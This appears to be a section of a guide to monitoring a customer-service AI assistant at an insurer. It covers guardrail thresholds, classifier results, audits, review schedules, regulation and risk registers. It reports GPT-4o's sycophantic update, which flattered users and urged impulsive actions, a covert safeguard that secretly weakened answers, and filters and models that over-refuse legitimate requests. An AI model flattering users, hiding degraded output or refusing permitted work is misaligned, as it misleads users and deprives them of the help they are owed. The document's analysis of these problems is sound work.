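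Average delays can mislead because some requests take much longer. The parts of one filter in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) take 38 milliseconds in total, but one request in a hundred takes more than 325. At the insurer that would be 10,000 conversations a month. Tight time limits also favour small models, which can be less precise. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) set a limit of 100 milliseconds for its filter for agents in live use. The smaller models it tested were competitive at rejecting improper requests but blocked far more legitimate ones.

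The permission check in step 4 uses fixed code because a model's judgement of a planned action can be unreliable. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the filter Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.4% of safe tasks when it checked a robot's plan, compared with 2.7% when it ran at the earlier perception stage.

### Rules, classifiers and models that read a policy

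A rule checks for a fixed pattern, such as a 16-digit number that could be a payment card. It gives the same result every time, and anyone can inspect it. But a rule that blocks the word "fraud" stops a customer who asks whether forgetting to mention an old leak counts as fraud, and lets through a customer who asks for help inventing a burglary.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as allowed or disallowed, then scores each new message. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier infers the rules from the labels and never receives the written policy, so changing the policy means collecting new examples and retraining.

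A policy-reading model receives the policy and the message together, reasons about them in writing, and returns a decision. The insurer could change such a filter by editing a paragraph, and its staff could read the reasoning behind a disputed block. However, this approach takes more time and computing. In some areas, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that its reasoning model should examine. In some cases, it also runs the reasoning model after the answer has gone out, which is more like monitoring.

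Some classifiers wrongly flag legitimate questions that use sensitive vocabulary. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested two classifiers that had not been trained for the task on 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions, such as whether posting radical slogans abroad is a crime under a particular article. One wrongly flagged 85 (36%) and the other 215 (90%). An insurer's customers ask about arson, theft and deaths every day, so a general-purpose filter could wrongly flag many of their questions too.

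### Choosing a threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which the software blocks a request. Suppose one in 10,000 of the insurer's million monthly conversations contains a disallowed request, such as a plea for help in faking a claim. That makes 100 disallowed requests and 999,900 permitted ones. If the filter catches 95% of the first group and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the second, then

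correct blocks = 0.95 × 100 = 95

wrongful blocks = 0.005 × 999,900 ≈ 5,000

Only 95 of about 5,095 blocks, or 1.9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct at the same catch rate, the wrongful-block rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%. So few blocks are correct because disallowed requests are rare, and a vendor's test set usually doesn't reproduce that low base rate. The transport study's classifier, at a threshold of 0.42, missed 2.0% of unsafe requests, wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe ones and was 97.7% accurate. At those error rates, it would block 98 disallowed requests and 27,000 legitimate ones in the insurer's traffic, making it less accurate than a filter that blocked nothing, which would be 99.99% accurate.

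Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Block at a score of | Disallowed requests caught | Permitted requests blocked | Correct blocks a month | Wrongful blocks a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 or more | 80% | 0.05% | 80 | 500 |
| 0.5 or more | 95% | 0.5% | 95 | 5,000 |
| 0.2 or more | 99% | 3% | 99 | 30,000 |

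Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 catches 15 more disallowed requests but adds 4,500 wrongful blocks, or 300 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.2 adds 6,250 wrongful blocks for each extra catch. If the insurer considers a missed request as bad as 1,000 wrongful blocks, 0.5 is the best of the three thresholds.

In general, if p is the probability that a request is disallowed, blocking it is worthwhile when

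p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

where C_block is the cost of a wrongful block and C_miss the cost of a miss. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the insurer should block anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being disallowed, although nearly all such requests are innocent. The filter's scores are not these probabilities. In the table, only 15 of the 4,515 requests that score between 0.5 and 0.9, about 0.3%, are disallowed.

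Anthropic applied this reasoning to Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin", a range of requests that the filters block even though the company knows they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin larger than for any earlier model because it judged that missing a harmful request could be catastrophic. Most of the insurer's misses are recoverable, so it should not copy a threshold that suits weapons research.

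### Results from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a guardrail on live traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) placed one filter on the input and another on the output of a Claude model. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content about chemical weapons, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained the filters on them. The guarded model refused over 95% of the attacks in a test set, compared with 14% without the filters. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. The filters increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7%.

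Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced that overhead with a cascade. A probe scores every exchange using little more than a weighted sum of numbers that the model already computes while writing. It averages over recent tokens, so one odd word does not trigger it. Exchanges with a high score, about 5.5% of traffic, go to a larger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. The system then decides whether to block the exchange using a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers ran the system in shadow mode for a month from 1 December 2025, scoring live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without blocking anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges would have gone through. The table compares the system with earlier designs.

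| Design | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Last generation: input filter and output filter | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computing and an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. The 87% comes from comparing a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 points from 2025. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, which used reset thresholds, the older design refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The saving in computing is the more convincing result. The 0.05% also covers every query the system flagged, including harmful ones, and neither account reports how many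 flags were mistaken. If the insurer's filter flagged 0.05% of conversations, it would block 500 a month. At most 100 of those blocks could be correct, so at least four in five would still be wrong.

A deployer using a closed model can't install a probe, because a probe needs access to the model's internal activations. The deployer can instead run gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label text according to a written policy, whose weights OpenAI released in October 2025. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that, given several policies at once, the larger model labelled 46.3% of texts correctly and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger model. A text counts as correct only if every label is right, so accuracy on individual policies is higher than these figures. With ten policies,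 a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would get all ten right for about 46% of texts, if its errors were independent.

OpenAI gives no wrongful-refusal rate for these models and warns that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them. It reports that safety reasoning by its internal version took up to 16% of all computing in some launches.

Fable 5's filters intervened far more often than the 0.05% rate in the shadow test. At launch, Anthropic reported that they triggered in under 5% of sessions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and these filters covered more subjects with a wider margin. A low refusal rate in one deployment is a poor guide to the rate in another, even at the same company.

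### What blocked requests add to the evidence

A guardrail records every decision it makes, and monitoring can use these records. The most obvious statistic, the number of blocks, is less informative about attacks than it seems. If disallowed requests at the insurer doubled from 100 to 200 a month, blocks would rise from 5,095 to about 5,190. The insurer would probably not notice, because the monthly count has a standard deviation of about 71 from chance alone. An increase in the wrongful-block rate from 0.5% to 0.6% would add 1,000 blocks and stand out immediately. A jump in blocks is therefore more likely to come from a new filter, or a new topic among ordinary customers, than from more misuse.

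Appeals help to separate these causes. Ten appeals a week about questions on arson cover, for example, point to a specific fault. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask users to report mistaken blocks, and each report is an example for the next round of training. Appeals understate the problem, though, because many customers telephone or give up instead, and a lack of appeals may mean that nobody found the button.

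Near misses are requests that almost got through or almost got blocked. For example, the output filter may stop an answer to a request that the input filter wrongly passed. A growing number of such cases is a warning, even though no customer has been harmed. Operators can also add up scores across requests. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, when signs of suspicious activity reach certain thresholds, the company can temporarily limit access while it reviews the activity.

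### How guardrails distort the measurements

Blocked answers disappear from the samples used to measure quality. Suppose 200,000 of the insurer's million conversations are about water damage, and the model gets 6% of those wrong and 1% of the rest, for an overall error rate of 2%. A new filter then wrongly blocks a tenth of the water-damage questions. The remaining 980,000 answers contain 800,000 × 1% + 180,000 × 6% = 18,800 errors, so the error rate falls slightly, to 1.92%. But 20,000 customers received no answer, and the share who got either a wrong answer or none has almost doubled, to 3.9%. The insurer should report both the error rate and this combined share.

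When Fable 5's filters flagged a question, independent testers could either have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer it or count it as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the substitute answers and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The overall score on the testing company Vals AI's index changed only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because the filters rarely flagged questions in other subjects. Both ways of scoring are valid, but a monitoring report that quotes one result without saying how flagged questions were counted can mislead its readers.

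A changed filter can also look like a changed model. The February 2026 forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* described a programming assistant that had suddenly become slower and "very different". The user turned on detailed logs and found the name of an older model, GPT-5.2, in the response. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms that the company sent traffic with signs of risky cybersecurity activity to GPT-5.2, when only a test version of the software displayed a notice. The post is one person's account and doesn't prove that a filter caused the switch, but it matches OpenAI's description.

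Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model originally had a safeguard that deliberately weakened answers to some requests about developing AI models, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested, and the company apologised a day after the launch and decided to make the safeguard visible. With a hidden safeguard, a deployer who measured a drop in quality could not have told whether the model had become worse or a filter had intervened.

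Ordinary software monitoring can miss even a visible block. On Anthropic's API, a request that the filters block returns the success code 200 with a field giving the reason the model stopped, unless the deployer has set up a substitute model. The filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so a retrieved passage can trigger a block that the customer's own words would not. The insurer therefore needs to log the stop reason, the model that answered, and the version and threshold of each of its own filters. When quality changes, it can then compare conversations with the same model from before and after a filter change.

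### Filters that go out of date

Fable 5's filters changed several times within months. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic added a retrained cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests. In August it rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related interventions by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With the next version of the model, cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session fell by about 60%. Because of these changes, a deployer could not have used a block rate recorded in June as a baseline in September.

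Fewer blocks don't prove that a filter has become more accurate, because raising the threshold would have the same effect. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the 60% fall to a change of policy, because the new version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities and the old one was not. For biology, the company checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests, but it published no miss rate for either version.

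The insurer's own filters become outdated in the same way. A new product brings unfamiliar words, a new kind of fraud differs from the training examples, and a storm fills the traffic with descriptions of destruction. Running a replacement filter in shadow mode for a few weeks shows how its decisions differ from the old one's before any customer depends on them. The periodic review should decide who may then change the threshold.

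### Auditing a guardrail

An audit has to sample both the requests that the filter blocked and those it allowed, though the blocked ones are easier to audit. In a random sample of 400 blocked requests at the insurer, reviewers should find only seven or eight that deserved to be blocked. They can also generate the answers that customers would have received, without sending them, and grade these alongside the usual sample so that the quality figures include the blocked conversations.

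Misses are much harder to find. If the filter catches 95 of 100 disallowed requests, the other five are hidden among 995,000 allowed conversations, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has a 0.5% chance of containing one. Finding none in the sample shows only that misses are probably below 0.3% of allowed conversations, which could still be almost 3,000 a month.

Sampling more heavily where misses are likely improves the estimate. Suppose 5,000 allowed conversations scored just below the threshold. Reviewers read 500 of these and find two disallowed requests, then read 500 of the other 990,000 and find none. The estimated number of misses is

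5,000 × 2/500 + 990,000 × 0/500 = 20

The filter would then be catching 95 of 115 disallowed requests, or 83%, instead of the 95% in the vendor's brochure. That estimate rests on only two cases, so the true number in the first group could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 70. There might also be many more in the second group. Running a slower policy-reading model over a large part of the allowed traffic, and having people check whatever it flags, narrows the range.

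Staff can also write disallowed requests and run them through a test copy of the system. If the filter stops 190 of 200, its catch rate for that kind of request is 95%, give or take three points. The test covers only the kinds of misuse that staff thought of, so it adds to the samples of real traffic but doesn't replace them.

### Whether a good guardrail makes review unnecessary

There is a good case for relying mainly on the guardrail to prevent a narrow, well-defined harm, because it checks every request and acts before the harm occurs, while a monthly review covers a sample of old conversations. For keeping one customer's claim details from another, the insurer's permission check in step 4 will be more effective than any number of reviewers.

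The assistant's wrong answer about slow leaks is a different kind of error, because nothing in that exchange resembles a disallowed request. Lowering the filter's threshold would block more customers without catching it. A more capable filter would not have the correct answer either. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model answered 14% of questions correctly and 82% incorrectly without looking anything up, and an insurer's current contract is far more obscure than the facts in that test.

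The insurer could have the filter check every answer against the policy wording. This is worth doing, but the filter would have approved the mistaken answer if its copy of the wording had come from the same faulty document collection. Human reviewers traced the error to the expired document, and the insurer added its automatic check on document dates because of their review.

Other errors can't be detected from a single conversation. If an assistant gives less complete answers to customers with poor English, each answer may still be acceptable, and the unfairness is visible only when someone compares the groups. A rise in the error rate from 2% to 3% also shows up only across thousands of answers. A guardrail's wrongful blocks can't be identified from its individual records either, because it logs each of its 5,000 mistakes a month as a disallowed request that it stopped.

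## Periodic review: when it happens and what it decides

Error counts, blocked requests and complaints are usually kept in different logs, and they don't lead to changes in the assistant until someone with the authority to change it looks at them together. A periodic review is a scheduled or triggered examination of this evidence that ends in a recorded decision.

### How a review runs

Hospitals have some of the more detailed written procedures. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for governing AI tools that assess the heart, recommends a named clinical owner for each tool and an oversight group with clinical, data-science, safety, privacy and legal expertise. Before launch, the group approves the intended and prohibited uses, the measurements to watch, how often to review the tool and how to report incidents. The vendor may supply updates, but the hospital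 stays responsible and keeps its own record of the version in use.

At the insurer, a monthly review on these lines could run as follows.

1. A week ahead, an engineer gathers the evidence: the error rate with its margin of error, blocks and appeals, complaints, and a list of everything that changed since the last review, including the judge model. The engineer adds 30 complete conversations drawn at random, because a fault that no category covers can only turn up in the conversations themselves.
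2. Each participant reads this and writes down a preferred decision and a main worry before the meeting. People who have already heard the manager's opinion are less likely to volunteer a different one.
3. The manager who owns the assistant meets a claims specialist, the engineer, a privacy lawyer and someone who answers customers' telephone calls. At least one participant should have no stake in the assistant's usage figures.
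4. They ask whether the baseline still describes the system, whether the measurements are sound, who received bad answers and whether anyone has told those customers.
5. The manager chooses one of five decisions and signs it.

| Decision | What happens | When it suits the insurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The assistant runs unchanged until the next review | Errors are near 2% and staff can explain the complaints |
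| Restrict | Staff take over some questions | Answers about water damage fail and the rest are fine |
| Roll back | The earlier model, prompt or documents return | A recent change did the damage and the old version still exists |
| Retest | The assistant keeps running while staff collect more evidence | The sample is too small to show whether errors rose |
| Retire | The assistant closes | Wrong answers cost more than the assistant saves |

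Retesting is the easiest decision to abuse, since a faulty assistant keeps answering customers during the retest. It needs a deadline and a default action if the deadline is missed. For example, staff could take over water-damage questions if the new results aren't ready by Friday. Rolling back may be impossible because the provider has withdrawn the old model, and a rollback would also restore any faults the old model had.

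If someone disagrees with the decision, the minutes should record the objection in that person's words, who overruled it and the evidence. They should also record what the objector expects to go wrong and when to check. After a dozen reviews, the insurer can compare these predictions with what happened and learn whose objections to take seriously. Every follow-up action gets an owner, a due date and a test of whether it worked, and the next meeting begins with the unfinished ones. Risks that remain go into the risk register.

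### Calendar reviews and triggered reviews

Practitioners have not settled how often to review a deployed model. Rao and colleagues report that participants at the NIST workshops asked "Does continuous really mean continuous?", how often to re-evaluate a system, and who can act on a finding. Berglund, whom they cite, also asks what should trigger a re-evaluation.

The usual triggers for a review are a new model version, a crossed threshold, an incident and a new use. A new version is the most convenient trigger, because the deployer can often compare old and new answers before any customer sees the new ones. After a crossed threshold, reviewers should check the measurement first, since replacing the judge model can by itself push the count over the threshold. After an incident, they need to find out whether the fault is still active and whom it has affected before looking for the cause.

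A new use is easy to miss because it may involve no change to the software. If the insurer's claims staff start pasting the assistant's answers into formal letters, an error that a customer might have questioned in a chat becomes a written statement of cover. No alert would detect the new use, but the telephone agent at the monthly review might well mention it.

Calendar reviews exist for cases like that one, and for slow changes that never cross a threshold. They are also the time to test the triggers. If an alert hasn't fired for a year, the assistant may be working well or the alert may be broken. The insurer can test the alert by adding 30 known wrong answers to a copy of the day's sample and checking whether it fires.

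### What a longer interval costs

Suppose that reviews happen every T months, that a fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two of them, and that only the next review finds it. A fault that starts t months after a review lasts T − t months, so the average delay is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (T − t) dt = T/2

or half the interval. A monthly review leaves a fault in place for half a month on average, and a quarterly one for a month and a half.

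At a million conversations a month, a rise in the insurer's error rate from 2% to 3% adds 10,000 wrong answers a month. The table multiplies monthly increases like this one by the average delays. The last column uses the cumulative-sum alert described earlier, which takes about three days to detect an error rate of 3% and one day to detect 4.8%.

| New error rate | Extra wrong answers, monthly review | Extra wrong answers, quarterly review | Extra wrong answers, daily alert |
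| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 5,000 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 4.8% | 14,000 | 42,000 | 930 |

These figures cover only the time until detection, and repair takes more time. They also depend on the alert leading to a review the same day. If the alert waits for the monthly meeting, the first column's figures apply to the insurer instead.

Reviews can also miss a fault that is there. If each one has a chance d of detecting it, an average of (1 − d)/d reviews fail before one succeeds, and the delay becomes

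T/2 + T × (1 − d)/d

Suppose a team grades 200 recent conversations a month and investigates if it finds eight or more errors. If the error rate rises from 2% to 3%, the team has about a one in four chance of noticing each month, and will notice after an average of 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 months. A quarterly review with an 80% chance of noticing would take an average of 3 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 2.25 months. Less frequent reviews can therefore detect a problem sooner if they use more evidence, although that evidence takes far more work to collect.

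Postponed meetings lengthen the wait for review by more than the average interval suggests, because a fault is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. If the gaps alternate between one month and three, the average gap is two months, but the average time from the start of a fault to the next review is (1² + 3²)/(2 × 4) = 1.25 months, compared with one month if the meetings were evenly spaced.

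Automatic alerts make frequent scheduled reviews less valuable, but still useful. If alerts catch 80% of faults within three days and reviews find the rest, the average delay is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 15 = 5.4 days with monthly reviews and 11.4 days with quarterly ones, compared with 15 and 45 days without alerts. But the faults that alerts miss still last as long as before, and they may include the worst ones.

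The same reasoning gives a rough answer to the workshop question about pace. If a review costs K, the alerts miss f faults a month and each missed fault costs h for every month it lasts, the total monthly cost is K/T + f × h × T/2. This is lowest at

T = √(2K / (f × h))

If a review costs $4,000, the alerts miss two faults a year and each missed fault does $20,000 of harm a month (all invented figures), the best interval between reviews is about a month and a half. If the harm were four times as great, the best interval would be half as long. The insurer can only guess at f, the rate of missed faults, because its alerts don't detect them, but to use the formula it must at least write the guess down.

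### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, reviewers at OpenAI approved a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, despite a warning. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told people what pleased them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and does not mention that anyone inside the company had doubts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions those doubts and describes the review in detail. The blogger Willison (2025), who had criticised the first account as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage.

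The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that training teaches a model to raise. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then put the finished model through its usual checks.

| Check before launch | What it measured | Outcome |
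| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not stop the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new model | Ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |

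No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The testers had not named sycophancy either, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease. It launched because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it now calls wrong.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. A model that had learned to please raters would do well on the test even if its answers had not improved. Reviewers can guard against this by checking whether each favourable metric is one that the change under review was designed to raise.

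It is harder to say whether the decision was unreasonable at the time. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't report how many testers objected to this one or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. Their unease was a strong reason to stop the launch if they had rarely felt it before, but a poor one if they found every new version slightly off. A written history of earlier objections would have helped the reviewers judge which was true.

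OpenAI's update was in use for only about five days. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Complaints built up fast because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. A deployer with a few thousand customers might have waited weeks for equally clear feedback.

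OpenAI then promised several changes to its reviews. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. Tests for sycophancy became part of the launch process. The company also planned a trial phase for volunteers in some cases and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

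OpenAI kept at least part of its promise. The system card it published with GPT-5 in August 2025 included results on sycophancy. Yet GPT-5 did badly that month on SpiralBench, the test with simulated users who are becoming delusional, and OpenAI updated the model in October to respond better to people in distress. A company that adds a test for its last failure can still miss a related one. GPT-4o wasn't safe after the rollback either, since it did worse than GPT-5 when Kirgis and colleagues tested both on the ChatGPT website that autumn. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

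### A deployer's gate for new versions

Deployers had no part in OpenAI's review and need their own. *Test Before You Deploy*, by Chishti and colleagues, describes how to build one from three components.

A production contract is a list of behaviours that the deployer's product depends on, each with a measurable limit, though it doesn't bind the provider. For the insurer, it might require the assistant to pass every claims decision to staff and to agree with the policy wording in force at least 97% of the time. A regression suite, the risk-grouped test set described earlier, tests these behaviours and logs the model's name, the prompt version and the time. A compatibility gate then compares each group's result with the contract. If any group falls short, the gate holds the update back until people have reviewed it. They can rewrite the prompt, change the workflow around the model or switch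 to a fallback, and then run the suite again.

Their trial shows why an average score isn't enough. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 still produced the requested file, but Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned an empty one, citing security. A program that expects a filled-in file would stop working with any of those three, though a person might prefer their caution.

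This supports the grouping of tests more than the gate. Chishti and colleagues typed the 25 prompts by hand into Claude's website, which shows no fixed version identifiers. They did not follow a deployer through a real update, so they can't report how many bad updates a gate stops or how many good ones it delays. They also say the 2023 fall in GPT-4's directly runnable code happened "without any version change", although Chen and colleagues had compared two separately named versions. This matters because a gate can keep out a new version only while the old one is still available. If the provider changes what it serves under the same name, the deployer is already using the changed version by the time the gate can detect it.

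Chishti and colleagues set their limits by intuition and leave the statistics as an open problem. If a group of 100 independent test questions must have a pass rate above 95%, a version whose true rate is 97% will fail by chance about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate is 93% will pass about 16% of the time. With ten such groups, a version with a true rate of 97% in every group has an 87% chance of failing at least one. The gate would then send most acceptable updates to review, and staff would soon learn to approve them without proper review. Larger groups help, as do a second run for any group that narrowly fails and reserving strict limits for the failures that matter most.

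### Review duties in law and standards

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duties, though many of their dates have changed. For high-risk systems, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life, following a written plan. The article sets no interval for reviews. Deployers must monitor these systems, tell the provider about risks and keep logs for at least six months.

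The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act because technical standards and national authorities were late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates for the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had been published by October.

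The monitoring duty may have started earlier for some products. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and serious incidents, as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in one group of regulated products. It notes that the original proposal postponed only the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, and both articles are in a later chapter. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the first of those sections, so a manufacturer could argue that it has nothing to monitor until 2028.

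The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Its safety chapter is for companies whose models are capable enough to pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but signatories agree to reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months and to update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions. European Parliament Research points out that only harmonised standards, not the code, can create a legal presumption of compliance, and that the European Commission had not yet requested any for these models.

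Both texts set deadlines for reporting a serious incident, counted from when the company becomes aware of it. The AI Act's figures below are from the 2024 text.

| Incident | AI Act, high-risk systems | Code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
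| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

With deadlines this short, a company can't wait for its next monthly meeting to decide whether an event counts as serious.

In the United States, memo M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to monitor AI uses that have a large effect on people's rights or safety, and to have humans review them periodically. Rao and colleagues cite the memo as a source of continuous monitoring requirements. It gave agencies until April 2026 to put these practices in place or, without a waiver, stop the use. M-25-21 dropped the minimum of one review a year set by the 2024 memo it replaced.

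In their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, bank regulators advised banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted. In October 2025 one of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told community banks that it does not require them to validate models annually.

Outside auditors certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a calendar year in between. The company must also hold internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", which it sets itself. The outside auditors examine how the company manages its AI, not whether the model's recent answers were correct.

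Little of this binds the insurer's assistant. The AI Act lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses, but not answering questions about home insurance. The insurer therefore has to choose its own review interval.

### Whether reviews take place

The most direct evidence comes from medicine, and mostly concerns tools other than language models. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the tool after launch. The title goes further than this finding, because a hospital may have a mechanism that the study does not report, particularly if the researchers wrote it up soon after launch. The sample is also so small that, even if it were random,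 finding none would be compatible with as many as 22% of such studies reporting formal oversight.

Other work is consistent with a gap but doesn't measure it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey of the literature, found only limited direct evidence on monitoring clinical AI in live use, from a small number of studies. *From Algorithm to Bedside* asserts, without giving a count, that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated, and that funding for such work is rare and legal requirements rarer.

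In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked at the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. Lunde could link 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been studied for outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. These figures don't show that reviews are missing, because a hospital could review a device every month without registering a trial. But for most of these devices, a review group would have little published evidence on patient outcomes to compare its own results with.

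## Risk registers: what they record and how they mislead

The insurer uses a risk register to track the risks that remain after a review. The register is a maintained list in which each risk has an estimate, an owner, controls and a threshold for action. NIST's guidance on cybersecurity risk, *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), quotes a looser US government definition, "a repository of risk information".

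An entry in a risk register describes something that may happen at this company, such as the assistant misstating what a policy covers. People often confuse the register with three other lists. An incident log records events that have happened, such as the assistant telling a customer that slow leaks were covered. A bug list records known defects, such as a search step that ignores document dates. A catalogue of AI harms lists what could go wrong with any such system, without estimates or owners. An incident may be a reason to raise an estimate in the register, and a catalogue may reveal a missing entry. Fixing a bug doesn't close a risk if other defects could cause the same event.

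### What each field is for

An entry starts with a cause, an event and a consequence, because nobody can estimate a risk from its topic alone. Quinn and colleagues contrast "I'm worried about floods" with a better version, in which a hurricane causes a storm surge that floods the data centre, damages file servers and costs the business revenue. "The assistant hallucinates" is also incomplete, because it leaves out what customers are told and what they lose.

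The consequence should include customers' losses. If the assistant wrongly tells people that their policy excludes burst pipes, some will never claim, and the insurer will save money. An entry that counted only the company's costs would make the error look like a benefit. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) counts harm to individuals, communities and society as well as to organisations.

Each row then gives estimates of likelihood and impact, before and after controls. Inherent risk is what the company would face if it did nothing, and residual risk is what remains after its controls. Quinn and colleagues mostly use "current risk", meaning the risk today, with some measures in place and others still to come. Likelihood needs a unit, such as events per month, or the estimates in different rows can't be compared.

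Each risk register entry has one named owner with the authority to change or stop the assistant. The indicator is a measurement that should move when the risk grows, and the threshold is the value at which the owner must act. The threshold should be low enough to leave time to respond before the harm becomes intolerable. The entry also needs a date for the next review and a closing condition that must be met before anyone may remove the entry.

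The risk register template in Quinn and colleagues' guidance has 12 elements, including the cost of the response. Indicators and assessment dates go in a separate, more detailed record. The template has a status field but no field for the condition under which an entry can be closed. Companies can add fields, and this one is worth adding because without it entries tend to stay indefinitely or disappear when someone tidies the spreadsheet.

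### One row, before and after drift

The insurer's entry on wrong answers about cover starts from a measured rate. At a 2% error rate and one million conversations a month, assuming one answer per conversation, the assistant gives 20,000 wrong answers a month. The other inputs are invented. In a trial with the search step switched off, 10% of answers were wrong. One wrong answer in 200 leads a customer to act on it, at a combined cost to customer and insurer of $1,000. The monthly cost is therefore

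20,000 / 200 × $1,000 = $100,000

with controls, and $500,000 without them.

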